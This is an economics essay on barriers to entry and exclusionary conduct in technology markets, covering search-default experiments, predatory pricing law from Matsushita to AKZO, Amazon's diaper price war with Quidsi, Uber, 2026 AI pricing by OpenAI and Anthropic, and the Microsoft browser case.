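Operating systems have a network effect that works through developers. People want a system with many programs, and developers want to write for a system with many users. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who tried the Microsoft case, called this the "applications barrier to entry" in 1999. Windows then had more than 70,000 programs. At its peak, IBM's OS/2 Warp had about 2,500 programs and 10 percent of the market. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to it before giving up in 1996.

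Schmalensee, who testified for Microsoft at the trial, cites Jackson's discussion as an example of focusing too much on a leader's strengths instead of asking what a newcomer would need. That criticism is fair for the figure of 70,000, because most people use only a handful of programs. But different people need different programs, and IBM's experience suggests that 2,500 were too few.

Microsoft argued that it had also had to recruit developers, which would mean there was no barrier by Stigler's definition. Jackson replied that when Microsoft entered the market, it had not faced a dominant rival with so many users and programs. If he was right, newcomers faced a cost that Microsoft never had, and the shortage of applications was a barrier under both definitions.

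Microsoft later had the same problem with phones. It paid developers to write apps for Windows Phone and wrote some of them itself. Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, said in 2017 that the system still had too few users for most companies to invest in it.

Programs that run on any operating system lower the barrier to entry for new operating systems. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, a study of default settings, recounts Microsoft's fear that the Netscape browser would become a base for such programs and make Windows less important. Much office software now runs in a browser, so laptop buyers have less reason to insist on Windows. The barrier remains higher for phones, where people still expect a separate app for their bank or bus company.

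### Switching costs

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for accounting software, and that moving its records and retraining its staff would cost $60,000. If it expects to use a replacement for three years, a rival with an equally good product must charge less than $80,000 a year to win its business. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $20,000 a year more than its rival without losing the customer.

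Switching costs are a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition if the current supplier signed up a customer who had no older system to abandon. They don't always leave buyers worse off, because suppliers may offer generous discounts to customers they expect to keep. They also matter less in a growing market, where many buyers are choosing their first system. Switching between free search engines takes only a few clicks, so the cost is tiny.

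### Defaults and the search experiment

Google says competition is one click away, while its critics say few people switch. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested both claims. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 American desktop users through an online survey panel and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them normally used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned these Google users to groups.

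| What the researchers asked Google users to do | Bing's share at first | Bing's share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1% | About 1% |
| Choose a default search engine, with no payment | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Use Bing for two weeks for $1, $10 or $25, then choose again | 60% | 22% |
| Use Bing for two days for $10, with no later reminder | 73% | About 40% |

When the researchers asked people to choose a search engine, almost all chose Google, which suggests that switching costs were not keeping them on it. In the researchers' model, the cost of changing engines is less than a cent when spread over time.

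But many of these people had only a weak preference. Paying people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31 percent. Paying them $25 raised it to 74 percent, which left about a quarter of searches on Google. Of the people who switched for $10, a third kept Bing when they had to choose again without payment. In a follow-up survey, 66 percent of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had become used to it.

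Allcott and colleagues conclude that people underestimate Bing because they have never tried it, and that being the default protects Google by keeping them from trying it. The survey answers could also be explained by people coming to like whatever they use every day. The estimated effect on market shares is much the same under either explanation, but the implications for Bing's quality differ. If habit is the cause, people had not underestimated Bing, and any latecomer would face the same difficulty.

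The group that switched for two days shows the effect of inattention. Nobody asked these people to choose again, and about 40 percent of their searches were still on Bing weeks later. That share was higher than in the two-week group, partly because more people accepted the shorter offer, but also because those who switched were more likely to stay. Of those who stayed and answered the survey, 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. By the model's estimate, about a third of users never reconsider their search engine.

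Using this model, the researchers estimated that Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11 to 24 percent if users paid attention, could switch at no cost and knew how good both engines were. Google would keep the other 76 percent. Making Bing the default on every browser would instead raise its share by 39 points, mostly because inattentive people would stay with it. Defaults can therefore shift a large part of the market, even though most of Google's users prefer Google.

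These estimates probably understate the long-run effect of defaults, because they mostly hold the quality of each engine fixed. If Bing had twice as many users, it would have more revenue to invest. The estimates also concern a well-known rival owned by Microsoft, and an unfamiliar start-up would presumably find it harder to get people to try its service. The sample was younger and better educated than the American public and excluded phones, where changing a default may be harder. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that addresses the lack of phone data by changing defaults on people's iPhones. Three of the five researchers on the desktop study had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

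Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared places that limited Google's role as the default search engine on Android phones with countries that had no such rules. Google's share fell by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area and by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey.

Differences in the rules help explain the gap. Decarolis and colleagues note that in Europe only people setting up new phones had to choose a search engine, while Russia asked all Android users to choose between Google and two local rivals. Turkey stopped Google from requiring phone makers to make its search engine the default, without asking users to choose one. Soon afterward, Huawei made Yandex, a Russian search engine, the default on its phones there. Vasquez Duque objects to treating these cases as one kind of evidence, since Russia also ended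 Google's exclusive contracts and Yandex may have benefited from national feeling. The objection is sound, and it makes the Turkish result more informative, because that result shows what can happen when the default itself changes.

Vasquez Duque finds that asking people to choose has never moved a leader's share by much more than 2 percent. But even a shift that small for the leader can be large for an entrant. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* that European rules requiring phones to offer a choice of browser eventually raised Firefox use by 113 percent on iPhones and 12 percent on Android. Firefox remains a minor browser on phones, but doubling its users could determine whether a small competitor is worth running.

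### User data

Search engines use people's clicks to improve their results. If people who type the same words keep clicking on the third result, the engine can move it to the top. A leader with more users has more clicks to learn from, which may keep its results better and its users loyal. In a theoretical model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller, rivals also see little point in investing because a leader with more data can copy their improvements cheaply, and the leader can then invest less too.

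Prüfer and colleagues later worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, to test how much the data matter (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva et al., 2025, *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*). They took 5,000 queries from a week in April 2020, ranging from very common to very rare. Cliqz answered each query using the same algorithm but different fractions of its past click data, down to 0.1 percent. More than 500 people rated the results for 493 of the queries, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced them.

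Cliqz's results for common queries were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20 percent of its data. Its results for rare queries, which made up 74 percent of searches, were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

That percentage partly reflects Cliqz's small size. A query counted as rare if Cliqz users entered it about once a week, and a larger engine would see many of the same queries far more often. Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7 percent of Bing searches were for queries that people had entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

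Allcott and colleagues also followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. They counted only improvements from changes in the ranking. Their estimates imply that the click rate rises by about half a percentage point each time the number of searches doubles. With access to Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

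This pattern supports Google's long-standing argument that returns to data diminish, since each extra search adds less than the one before. But it also implies that the data barrier is much higher for a start-up than for Bing. A newcomer with a thousandth of the leader's data is ten doublings behind, which would lower its click rate by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of Bing's rate. The estimate is less certain for popular queries, since new queries rarely attract that many searches.

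A rival's worse search results protect the leader only if users care about the difference. To test this, Allcott and colleagues had their browser extension reverse the order of results on each Bing page for some of the people who had agreed to try Bing. Those people clicked on the top link much less and gave Bing lower ratings. Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, although the true effect might be as large as 9 points. In the researchers' model, giving Bing all of Google's click data barely changes market shares.

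Klein and colleagues think that sharing data is necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker than they suggest, at least for a rival of Bing's size. Google overtook Yahoo despite having fewer users, so a better algorithm can sometimes make up for less data.

### Barriers that firms build

Most of these barriers would exist even if every leading firm had always obeyed the law, but firms can also make them higher.

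| Barrier | Where it comes from | How a leader can raise it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost | Code is expensive to write and cheap to copy | Tying up so many customers that a rival can't recover its costs | A larger market, rented servers |
| Network effects | People want to reach other people | Blocking messages to and from rival services | Multi-homing, services that are useful without friends |
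| Shortage of applications | Developers follow users | Discouraging programs that run on several systems | Software that runs in a browser |
| Switching costs | Records and skills are specific to one product | Charging customers to leave or making records hard to export | Standard file formats, many first-time buyers |
| User data | Engines learn from clicks | Paying to receive most of the searches | Better algorithms, access to shared data |
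| Defaults | A new device needs some initial setting | Paying for the default position or owning the browser | Reasons to try a rival |

A barrier to entry can be illegal only if it comes from the leading firm's own conduct. The effect of that conduct is hard to measure because it depends on how difficult entry already is. A small act of exclusion may do great harm where an entrant already needs 30 of 100 users to join at once, but almost none where people can easily use two services.

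Default settings show how hard it is to separate natural barriers from those that firms build. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and devices, which suggests that the position is valuable. But about 95 percent of participants in the desktop experiment used Chrome, Google's own browser, where its search engine is the default without Google paying anyone. The experiment therefore measures the power of a default well, but it is much weaker evidence of how much of that power Google owes to its contracts.

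## Predatory pricing in software, online retail and AI

Critics attribute the technology firms' lasting position partly to below-cost pricing. In predatory pricing, a firm sells below cost to drive out or discipline a rival, then raises its price once the rival has left or given in. Whether this works depends largely on barriers to entry, because without them the higher price would attract new rivals.

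### Low prices with innocent explanations

A firm with lower costs than its rivals can drive them out of business while making a profit on every sale, so unlike a predatory firm, it does not need to raise its prices later to recover losses.

Introductory pricing looks more like predation, because the price starts below cost and rises later. Suppose a payroll service costs $5 a month to run for each customer, and the seller gives away three months and then charges $12. It loses $15 per new customer and earns that back in a little over two months of paid service, even if every rival stays in business. A predator's plan is profitable only if rivals leave or stop competing hard. To tell the two apart, a judge can ask whether the low price would have made sense if all the rivals had survived.

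Other products stay free permanently because advertisers pay for them. If answering a search costs 1 cent and the advertisements beside it bring in 3 cents, the search engine makes a profit at a price of zero. A test for predatory pricing that compared only the user's price with the cost would classify every free radio station as predatory.

Network effects make the distinction harder to draw. In the earlier example of a messaging service with 100 users, a newcomer needed to attract 30 of them before the rest would follow. It might pay people to join, and the established service might pay the same people to stay. Both would be selling at a loss, but the newcomer's subsidy would create competition while the established service's would prevent it. Kaplow (2018), an economist and lawyer at Harvard, argues that analysts have overlooked how greatly the harm from discouraging honest price cuts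 varies with why firms make them. Discouraging the newcomer's offer, for example, could deprive customers of their only alternative, while discouraging a dominant firm's brief discount might do them little harm.

### The cost test

In 1975 Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner, two Harvard law professors, proposed that a price be considered predatory if it is below marginal cost. Company accounts rarely show marginal cost, so they suggested using average variable cost, which is the sum of the costs that change with output, divided by the number of units. They reasoned that a firm selling above marginal cost gains something on each sale, and that such a price usually drives out only less efficient rivals. Lower courts soon adopted versions of the rule, but the Supreme Court has never chosen a cost measure.

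The variable-cost test suits factories better than software companies. In the earlier example, a program cost $100 million to write and costs $1 a copy to deliver. Its owner has already spent the $100 million, so it can charge $1.50 and easily pass the test. A newcomer with the same costs would need $2 a copy to cover them, even if it won all 100 million customers, so no sensible investor would fund its program. A price can therefore keep out an equally efficient rival without being below variable cost. If copies cost nothing to deliver, as with most downloads, even a price of a few cents passes. Microsoft's free browser is the best-known example of the test's limits in software.

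Economists have suggested cost measures that would catch more low prices. *Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, favors adding long-run average incremental cost, which includes what a firm spent to develop the product. For 100 million copies of the example program, that cost is $2 a copy, so a price of $1.50 would fail the test. But the figure depends on the sales forecast, and rises to $3 if the company expects to sell only 50 million copies. A company whose program has flopped may also sensibly sell it for $1.50 to recover some of what it spent, without intending to harm competitors.

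### Matsushita and Brooke Group

In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers, including Zenith, claimed that Japanese companies had conspired for some twenty years to sell sets in the United States at a loss. The Supreme Court found the claim implausible by five votes to four. Zenith and RCA still had the two largest shares of the American market, and the Japanese companies showed no sign of gaining the monopoly they would have needed to recover their losses. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful." The Court required plaintiffs to present stronger evidence than usual to get such a case to trial.

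*Brooke Group* (1993) arose from a price war over generic cigarettes. Liggett had introduced cheap generics in 1980, and Brown & Williamson, a larger company with about 12 percent of the cigarette market, began selling its own in 1984. Liggett said Brown & Williamson gave wholesalers such large rebates that it was selling below average variable cost, to pressure Liggett into raising its prices. Areeda argued Liggett's side before the US Supreme Court, telling the justices that Liggett had to match the rebates to keep the wholesalers it depended on.

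Liggett lost Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson (1993) in the US Supreme Court by six votes to three. The Court held that a plaintiff must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the defendant's cost, and that the defendant had a reasonable prospect of recoupment, which means earning back its losses through later market power. In monopolization cases the standard is a "dangerous probability" of recoupment. The majority accepted that Liggett had enough evidence of below-cost pricing over 18 months. But Brown & Williamson could have recouped its losses only if the other big cigarette makers had also kept prices high without an agreement, and the majority thought this too unlikely. It reasoned that below-cost pricing without recoupment may hurt a rival but benefits buyers.

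*The Law of Exclusionary Pricing* (Hovenkamp, 2006) attributes plaintiffs' difficulty in winning predatory pricing cases to the combination of the Areeda-Turner test and *Brooke Group*. The small number of successful suits since *Brooke Group* is therefore poor evidence that predation is rare.

### How long a predator must stay protected

Suppose a firm loses $100 million at the end of each of two years, and its rival then leaves. The firm now earns $60 million a year more than it would have earned with the rival present. The interest rate is 10 percent. By the end of the second year, the losses amount to 100 × 1.1 + 100 = $210 million, because the first loss has cost a year's interest. At that date, *n* years of extra profit are worth

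60 × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 million dollars.

| Years before new rivals arrive | Value of the gains if success is certain | Expected value if success is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $149 million | $75 million |
| 4 | $190 million | $95 million |
| 5 | $227 million | $114 million |
| 12 | $409 million | $204 million |
| 13 | $426 million | $213 million |
| Forever | $600 million | $300 million |

The firm needs five protected years to come out ahead. If it has only an even chance of driving the rival out, it needs thirteen. If the chance is below 35 percent, the plan loses money on average even with permanent protection, since 0.35 × 600 = 210.

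A price war costs the same whether or not the market is easy to enter, but the gains end when a new rival arrives. A discount on a product that any shop can stock is therefore unlikely to pay for itself, while a discount that wins a network of users might, because those users make entry difficult for years. How ruthless the firm is and how badly its rival suffers don't affect this calculation.

### The European rule

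European regulators don't have to prove recoupment, as the European Court of Justice confirmed in a 2009 case against France Télécom. The court had set out its test for predatory pricing in *AKZO* (1991). AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group, had threatened a small British company that sold additives to flour millers, demanding that it stop selling to plastics makers, a business it had recently entered. AKZO then cut its own prices to flour millers. The court held that a dominant firm abuses its position if it prices below average variable cost. A price above that level but below average total cost, which includes fixed costs, is also illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

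The difference from American law on recoupment is smaller than it looks, because the European rule applies only to dominant firms. A regulator that has shown lasting dominance has usually shown that entry is difficult, which is most of what an American plaintiff must prove about recoupment. The treatment of fixed costs may matter more for software, because most of its costs are fixed.

In 2019 the European Commission fined Qualcomm €242 million for selling phone chips below cost to two important customers, Huawei and ZTE, between 2009 and 2011. Qualcomm's target was Icera, a British start-up. A court largely upheld the decision in 2024 but slightly reduced the fine. Icera had left the business long before, so the ruling came too late to restore the competition it had offered.

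### Why predation might be irrational

Economists of the Chicago school argued that a rational firm would almost never attempt predation. John McGee made the case in 1958 after studying the trial record of Standard Oil, the company most famous for ruining rivals with low prices. If a firm with 80 percent of a market sells at a loss of $1 a unit and a rival with 20 percent matches its price, the larger firm loses four times as much. The rival can borrow, or close until prices recover. Even if it goes bankrupt, someone else can buy its plant cheaply and reopen it. Buying the rival would usually cost the predator less than fighting it. Econlib finds a "glaring hole" in Khan's history of predation where she discusses Standard Oil.

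These arguments assume that the rival can pay for a long price war. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan reply that lenders often can't tell whether a young company is losing money because a larger one is undercutting it or because it is badly managed. Sensible lenders therefore make further loans depend on results. A predator can then cut off the company's funding by making its results worse, even if the company is efficient. The theory fits start-ups especially well, because many need new funding every year or two.

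A predator may also gain in markets where it never cut its prices. Suppose a firm operates in 20 cities and loses $10 million ruining a newcomer in one of them. If potential rivals elsewhere take this as a warning, the firm may earn back more than $10 million in the other 19. A judge who looked for recoupment only in the first city would find none. AKZO's threat was similar, since the company cut prices in one business to protect another.

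Malcolm Burns examined the American Tobacco Company's purchases of competitors between 1891 and 1906 and found that its alleged predation lowered the price it paid for them, including those it had never attacked. This suggests that a company can use a price war to buy competitors more cheaply, whereas McGee treated price wars and purchases as alternatives.

Network effects and targeted discounts further weaken the Chicago arguments. A dominant platform may need to keep a newcomer below a critical number of users for only a few months. It may be able to do this by discounting only to a few key customers, as Qualcomm did, which avoids losses on its other sales. A bankrupt rival's assets are also worth little if the main one was its users and they have since left.

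Judges have taken some notice of these theories. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a federal appeals court said in 2003 that it would no longer treat predation claims with the old skepticism. The case concerned American Airlines, which had added flights and cut fares on routes that small carriers had entered, then reversed those changes when the carriers left. The government still lost because it could not show that the fares were below an acceptable measure of cost.

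The replies show that predation can be rational under particular conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Economists have only a few well-studied historical cases from which to judge that.

### Amazon and Quidsi

Khan's 2017 article tells the best-known modern story of predatory pricing. Quidsi ran Diapers.com, a fast-growing online shop for baby products. Amazon approached the founders about buying the company in 2009, but they declined. Amazon then cut its diaper prices by up to 30 percent, and Quidsi's managers found that whenever they changed a price, Amazon's software quickly responded. In September 2010 Amazon started a program for parents with free shipping and large diaper discounts. Quidsi calculated that Amazon would lose $100 million on diapers in three months. Quidsi's growth slowed, it struggled to raise more money, and it sold itself to Amazon that November for about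 $545 million. Amazon later reduced the discounts.

The House Antitrust Subcommittee's staff added internal documents to this account. In one email, an Amazon executive called Diapers.com the company's main short-term competitor and wrote that Amazon had to match its prices "no matter what the cost." At a 2020 hearing, a subcommittee member told Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, that the documents showed the company was willing to lose more than $200 million on diapers in one month. Bezos replied that selling diapers cheaply to attract new parents was a traditional idea in retail.

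The documents and Quidsi's estimate make below-cost pricing likely, though Amazon's full diaper costs are not public. Quidsi's difficulty in raising money closely matches the theory of limited finance. The case that Amazon could recoup its losses is weaker, because Walmart, Target, supermarkets and pharmacies all sell diapers, and Amazon could not have raised prices far without losing parents to them. Amazon closed Quidsi in 2017, saying it had been unable to make the business profitable.

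Khan argues that a judge should look for recoupment elsewhere. A retailer with millions of products can raise prices on some of them, or charge outside sellers more, and shoppers will hardly notice because online prices change constantly. Parents who joined the program may also have kept buying from Amazon for years. That last gain, however, is the one Bezos described, and it did not require Quidsi to fail.

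She also suggests that the episode deterred other entrants and their investors. Truth on the Market's *Is Amazon Guilty of Predatory Pricing?* (2019) objects that a predator is very unlikely to keep new entrants out where capital is plentiful. The later career of Marc Lore, one of Quidsi's founders, supports the objection. In 2014 he started another online retailer, Jet.com, raised hundreds of millions of dollars for it, and sold it to Walmart two years later for about $3.3 billion. Amazon's example should have deterred Lore more than any other founder, though his success in raising money doesn't prove that nobody was deterred.

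In Khan's other main example, e-books, the dispute is about costs. Amazon sold many bestsellers for $9.99, less than it paid publishers for them, and by 2009 it had about 90 percent of American e-book sales. The Justice Department decided that this was not predation because Amazon's e-book business as a whole had been consistently profitable. Khan replies that officials should have examined the bestsellers separately. Amazon did lose money on those bestsellers while profiting on e-books overall, and the law gives no clear answer about which group of products to use. A shop that sells milk at a loss to attract customers would fail Khan's version of the cost test, even if it had no prospect of recoupment.

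Amazon's low overall profits don't show whether it priced below cost, because a company that spends its earnings on new warehouses and businesses will report little profit even if it makes money on everything it sells. Truth on the Market points out that Khan's evidence included a chart by the analyst Benedict Evans, which set Amazon's soaring revenue against its tiny profits.

Khan would replace the recoupment requirement for dominant platforms with a presumption that their below-cost prices are predatory. ITIF (2023) calls her proposed reforms unnecessary and harmful. A presumption would make cases like Quidsi's much easier to bring and add legal risk to the price wars that small firms lose. It would also discourage some discounts that would only have benefited shoppers, since the dominant firm could never have recouped its losses.

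### Ride-hailing and venture predation

Wansley and Weinstein (2023), two law professors, argue in *Venture Predation* that investors may profit from predation even if the company never does. Uber is one of their main examples. Its fares were often much lower than taxi fares, while its drivers seemed to earn more than taxi drivers. According to Fortune (2023), Uber raised $24 billion from investors and spent part of it on subsidizing both fares and driver pay. Passengers assumed that the app had made the business more efficient. Some taxi companies went bankrupt.

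Venture capitalists buy shares in a young company and hope to sell them within several years. Wansley and Weinstein argue that they can therefore profit from predatory pricing as long as later buyers believe the company will recoup its losses. In the earlier example, early investors pay for the price war, at a cost of $210 million by the end of the second year. They persuade buyers that the company has an even chance of earning an extra $60 million a year forever, a prospect worth $300 million. They sell at that price and gain $90 million. If the true chance was only 10 percent, the prospect was worth $60 million, and the buyers have lost $240 million.

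This undermines a premise of *Matsushita* and *Brooke Group*, that firms will rarely attempt predation they can't recoup. *Brooke Group*'s point about buyers still holds, since passengers gain if investors subsidize their rides and fares never rise above the competitive level. The harm then falls on the later shareholders, and on efficient rivals that closed because they had less money to cover losses. Wansley and Weinstein also worry that capital goes to subsidies instead of real innovations, and they consider changes to securities regulation as well as antitrust law.

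The argument that Uber priced predatorily and misled investors is stronger on pricing than on deception. A ride has a large variable cost, the driver's pay, so a fare that doesn't cover it would fail even the Areeda-Turner test. Uber went public in 2019 at $45 a share, and early shareholders could sell long before it reported its first annual operating profit, in 2023. But the shares had roughly doubled by mid-2025, so people who bought at the offering and kept them did not overpay.

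It is also unclear how much of Uber's later profit came from weakened competition. The company cut costs, added food delivery and raised fares. Lyft survived, and many drivers and passengers keep both apps on their phones, which limits what either company can charge. Subsidies were also a plausible way to start a service that needs drivers and passengers at the same time. Uber's finances fit the theory well, but the evidence that it gained the power to overcharge is mixed.

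### AI services in 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to documents described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) reports that the loss excludes $2.6 billion in employee stock pay. The adjusted loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, which may look like a clear case of selling below cost.

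The cost test, however, compares the price of a service with the cost of supplying it. OpenAI's costs on the adjusted measure were about $20.9 billion, but this included research and the training of future models. Its average price was below the cost of serving users only if serving them accounted for more than $10 billion of the total.

龙's *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* lists OpenAI's first-quarter revenue as $5.7 billion and its costs of revenue, mostly for running the models, as $3.5 billion. That left a gross profit of about $2.2 billion, or 39 percent of revenue. OpenAI's services therefore brought in more than they cost to run, but the company still had an operating loss of $9.3 billion because it spent $8.6 billion on research and development.

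Net losses are even less informative about prices, because they include accounting charges such as changes in the estimated value of securities a company has issued. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion that year. Low prices alone could not have caused a loss larger than the company's spending. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, attributes most of it to such accounting charges. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of that year.

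As with Amazon's bestsellers, OpenAI's positive average gross margin can hide a loss on one product. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent and Luna by 80 percent. Suppose Luna had previously earned the company's average margin, so that each dollar of sales cost 61 cents to serve. After the cut, the same usage would bring in 20 cents, and OpenAI would lose money on it unless serving costs fell by about two-thirds. Small models may well have had higher margins than the average, so a plaintiff would need to investigate Luna's actual serving costs.

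OpenAI began showing advertisements to free ChatGPT users in February 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year on an annualized basis, about 2 percent of the company's annualized revenue. If advertising grows enough to cover the cost of free use, ChatGPT will resemble an ad-funded search engine. Until then, free use is closer to an introductory offer, which OpenAI can also justify by the number of people who later subscribe.

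Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September that they were passing efficiency savings on to customers. In the Chinese commentary *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, 研外之意 doubts OpenAI's explanation. Amazon's cloud business cut prices more than 100 times between 2006 and 2018 while making a profit, whereas OpenAI has an operating loss, which 研外之意 takes as a sign that investors are paying for the discounts. OpenAI's first-quarter accounts weaken that inference, since research spending explains most of the loss, but they predate the deepest price cuts. The commentary also mentions a secret technique that reportedly halved OpenAI's cost of running models, though halving the cost would not have been enough to cover the 80 percent price cut in the Luna example.

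Training costs are harder to treat. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the expense doesn't count under Areeda and Turner's rule. Yet a company that stopped training new models would soon lose customers to those that continued, which makes training more like a regular expense than the one-time cost of writing a program. OpenAI's prices might well fail a test based on long-run costs. Anthropic's accounts suggest that prices in this business can cover such costs. Lorica calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, including training, in the second quarter, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. Anthropic's customers and prices differ from OpenAI's, so this doesn't show what OpenAI's margins are.

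Even if a plaintiff could prove that some prices were below cost, recoupment would be hard to prove. The News International's *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (2026) describes a plan to win back business customers from Anthropic, which is an ordinary reason to cut prices. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, well above OpenAI's, although the two companies count some sales differently. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp whom Nolan quotes, expects the price war to make it harder for both companies to profit, whereas recoupment would require later profits large enough to cover the losses from the price cuts.

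The theory of limited finance also fits this rivalry poorly, because both companies can raise enormous sums. It could fit a small developer that has to match their prices without similar funding. Venture predation is harder to rule out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a public listing until 2027. That valuation could reflect investors' expectations of monopoly prices or only of a very large market.

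## Exclusion through contracts, tying and self-preferencing

Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, and paid some companies to distribute it. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found nothing illegal in those prices but ruled against Microsoft for other conduct, such as contracts that kept a rival browser off new computers. The later federal suits against Google, Amazon and Apple also mainly allege exclusion rather than below-cost pricing.

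### Four practices that can exclude rivals

In exclusive dealing, a distributor or customer agrees to deal with only one supplier. Suppose a new browser needs 30 percent of users before developers will write programs for it. If the leader has exclusive contracts with the companies that supply 75 percent of users, the newcomer will fall short even if it wins the other 25 percent. But a supplier that trains a distributor's staff may reasonably want them to promote its product rather than a rival's. Since nearly every sales contract takes some business from other sellers, courts ask how much of the market the contracts close off.

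A firm ties two products when it sells one only to buyers who also take the other. Those buyers are then less likely to pay for a rival's version of the second product, even a better one. Tying can also save buyers and sellers trouble. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of including spell checkers in word processors, and noted that without such savings people would buy a computer's keyboard, memory and disk drive separately.

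A search engine is self-preferencing if it lists its own shopping service above competing ones. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for this in 2017, after finding that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page of results. A rival ranked that low gets fewer visitors, so it earns less and has less to spend on improving its service. Google replied that people find products and prices more useful than links to other comparison sites. The FTC had accepted a similar explanation when it closed its own investigation in 2013. American law has no separate offense of self-preferencing, so a plaintiff has to present it as some other kind of exclusion.

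Under a most-favored-customer term, a seller promises a platform that it won't charge less elsewhere. Suppose a seller needs to keep $63 from each sale. It must charge $90 on a marketplace that takes 30 percent, but only $70 on a new one that takes 10 percent. If the first marketplace forbids lower prices elsewhere, the seller will probably charge $90 on both, and the newcomer's low fee won't attract any shoppers. Platforms argue that without these terms, people would use their sites to compare products and then buy somewhere cheaper, leaving the platform unpaid.

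### The Microsoft test

All four practices can help or harm customers, so a judge needs a way to tell which they do in a particular case. The D.C. Circuit set out these steps for a firm that has monopoly power:

1. The plaintiff must show that the conduct harms competition, and not just a competitor.
2. The monopolist can then offer a justification, such as lower costs or a better product.
3. The plaintiff can rebut the justification, for instance by showing that it is a pretext.
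4. If the justification stands, the plaintiff must prove that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Intent matters only as evidence of the conduct's likely effect. An email about crushing a rival proves nothing by itself if the company planned to do so by making a better product.

The court ruled against most of Microsoft's conduct because the company did not adequately justify it, so the judges rarely had to weigh harm against benefit. The ruling therefore offers little guidance for harder cases, where a practice both improves a product and shuts out a rival.

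### Netscape and Java

Microsoft feared Netscape's browser, Navigator, because developers could use it to write programs that did not depend on Windows. Sun Microsystems' Java technology posed the same threat. Microsoft set out to keep the number of Navigator users too low to attract developers.

The two cheapest ways to distribute a browser were to have PC makers install it on new machines and to have internet access providers include it in their software. Microsoft tried to control both channels, and the appeals court considered its conduct in each separately.

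| Microsoft's conduct | Ruling on monopolization | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barring PC makers from removing Internet Explorer's icon or promoting rival browsers at start-up | Illegal | It kept rivals off new PCs without an adequate justification |
| Barring PC makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop | Lawful | Replacing it would drastically alter Microsoft's product |
| Mixing browser code with Windows code and taking away the uninstall option | Illegal | Microsoft offered no justification |
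| Sometimes opening Internet Explorer for users who had chosen another browser | Lawful | The plaintiffs did not answer Microsoft's technical reasons |
| Exclusive deals with access providers, software developers and Apple | Illegal | They closed off distribution without an adequate justification |
| Promotional deals with website publishers | Not proved illegal | The plaintiffs showed no substantial effect on Navigator |
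| Making a faster version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's | Lawful | Programs ran faster |
| Misleading Java developers and threatening Intel | Illegal | Microsoft offered no justification |

The rule about icons discouraged PC makers from adding Navigator without forbidding it. Two browsers would confuse some beginners, whose support calls would be expensive for the PC makers. Since the makers couldn't remove Internet Explorer, many left Navigator out. Microsoft disputed this, but it had described a single icon as less confusing in its own presentations to PC makers.

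Fourteen of the fifteen largest internet access providers in North America had exclusive deals with Microsoft. AOL, the most important of them, agreed not to supply a rival browser to more than 15 percent of its subscribers. Microsoft's only justification for the deals was that it wanted developers to keep writing for Windows, which the judges took to mean that it wanted to keep its monopoly.

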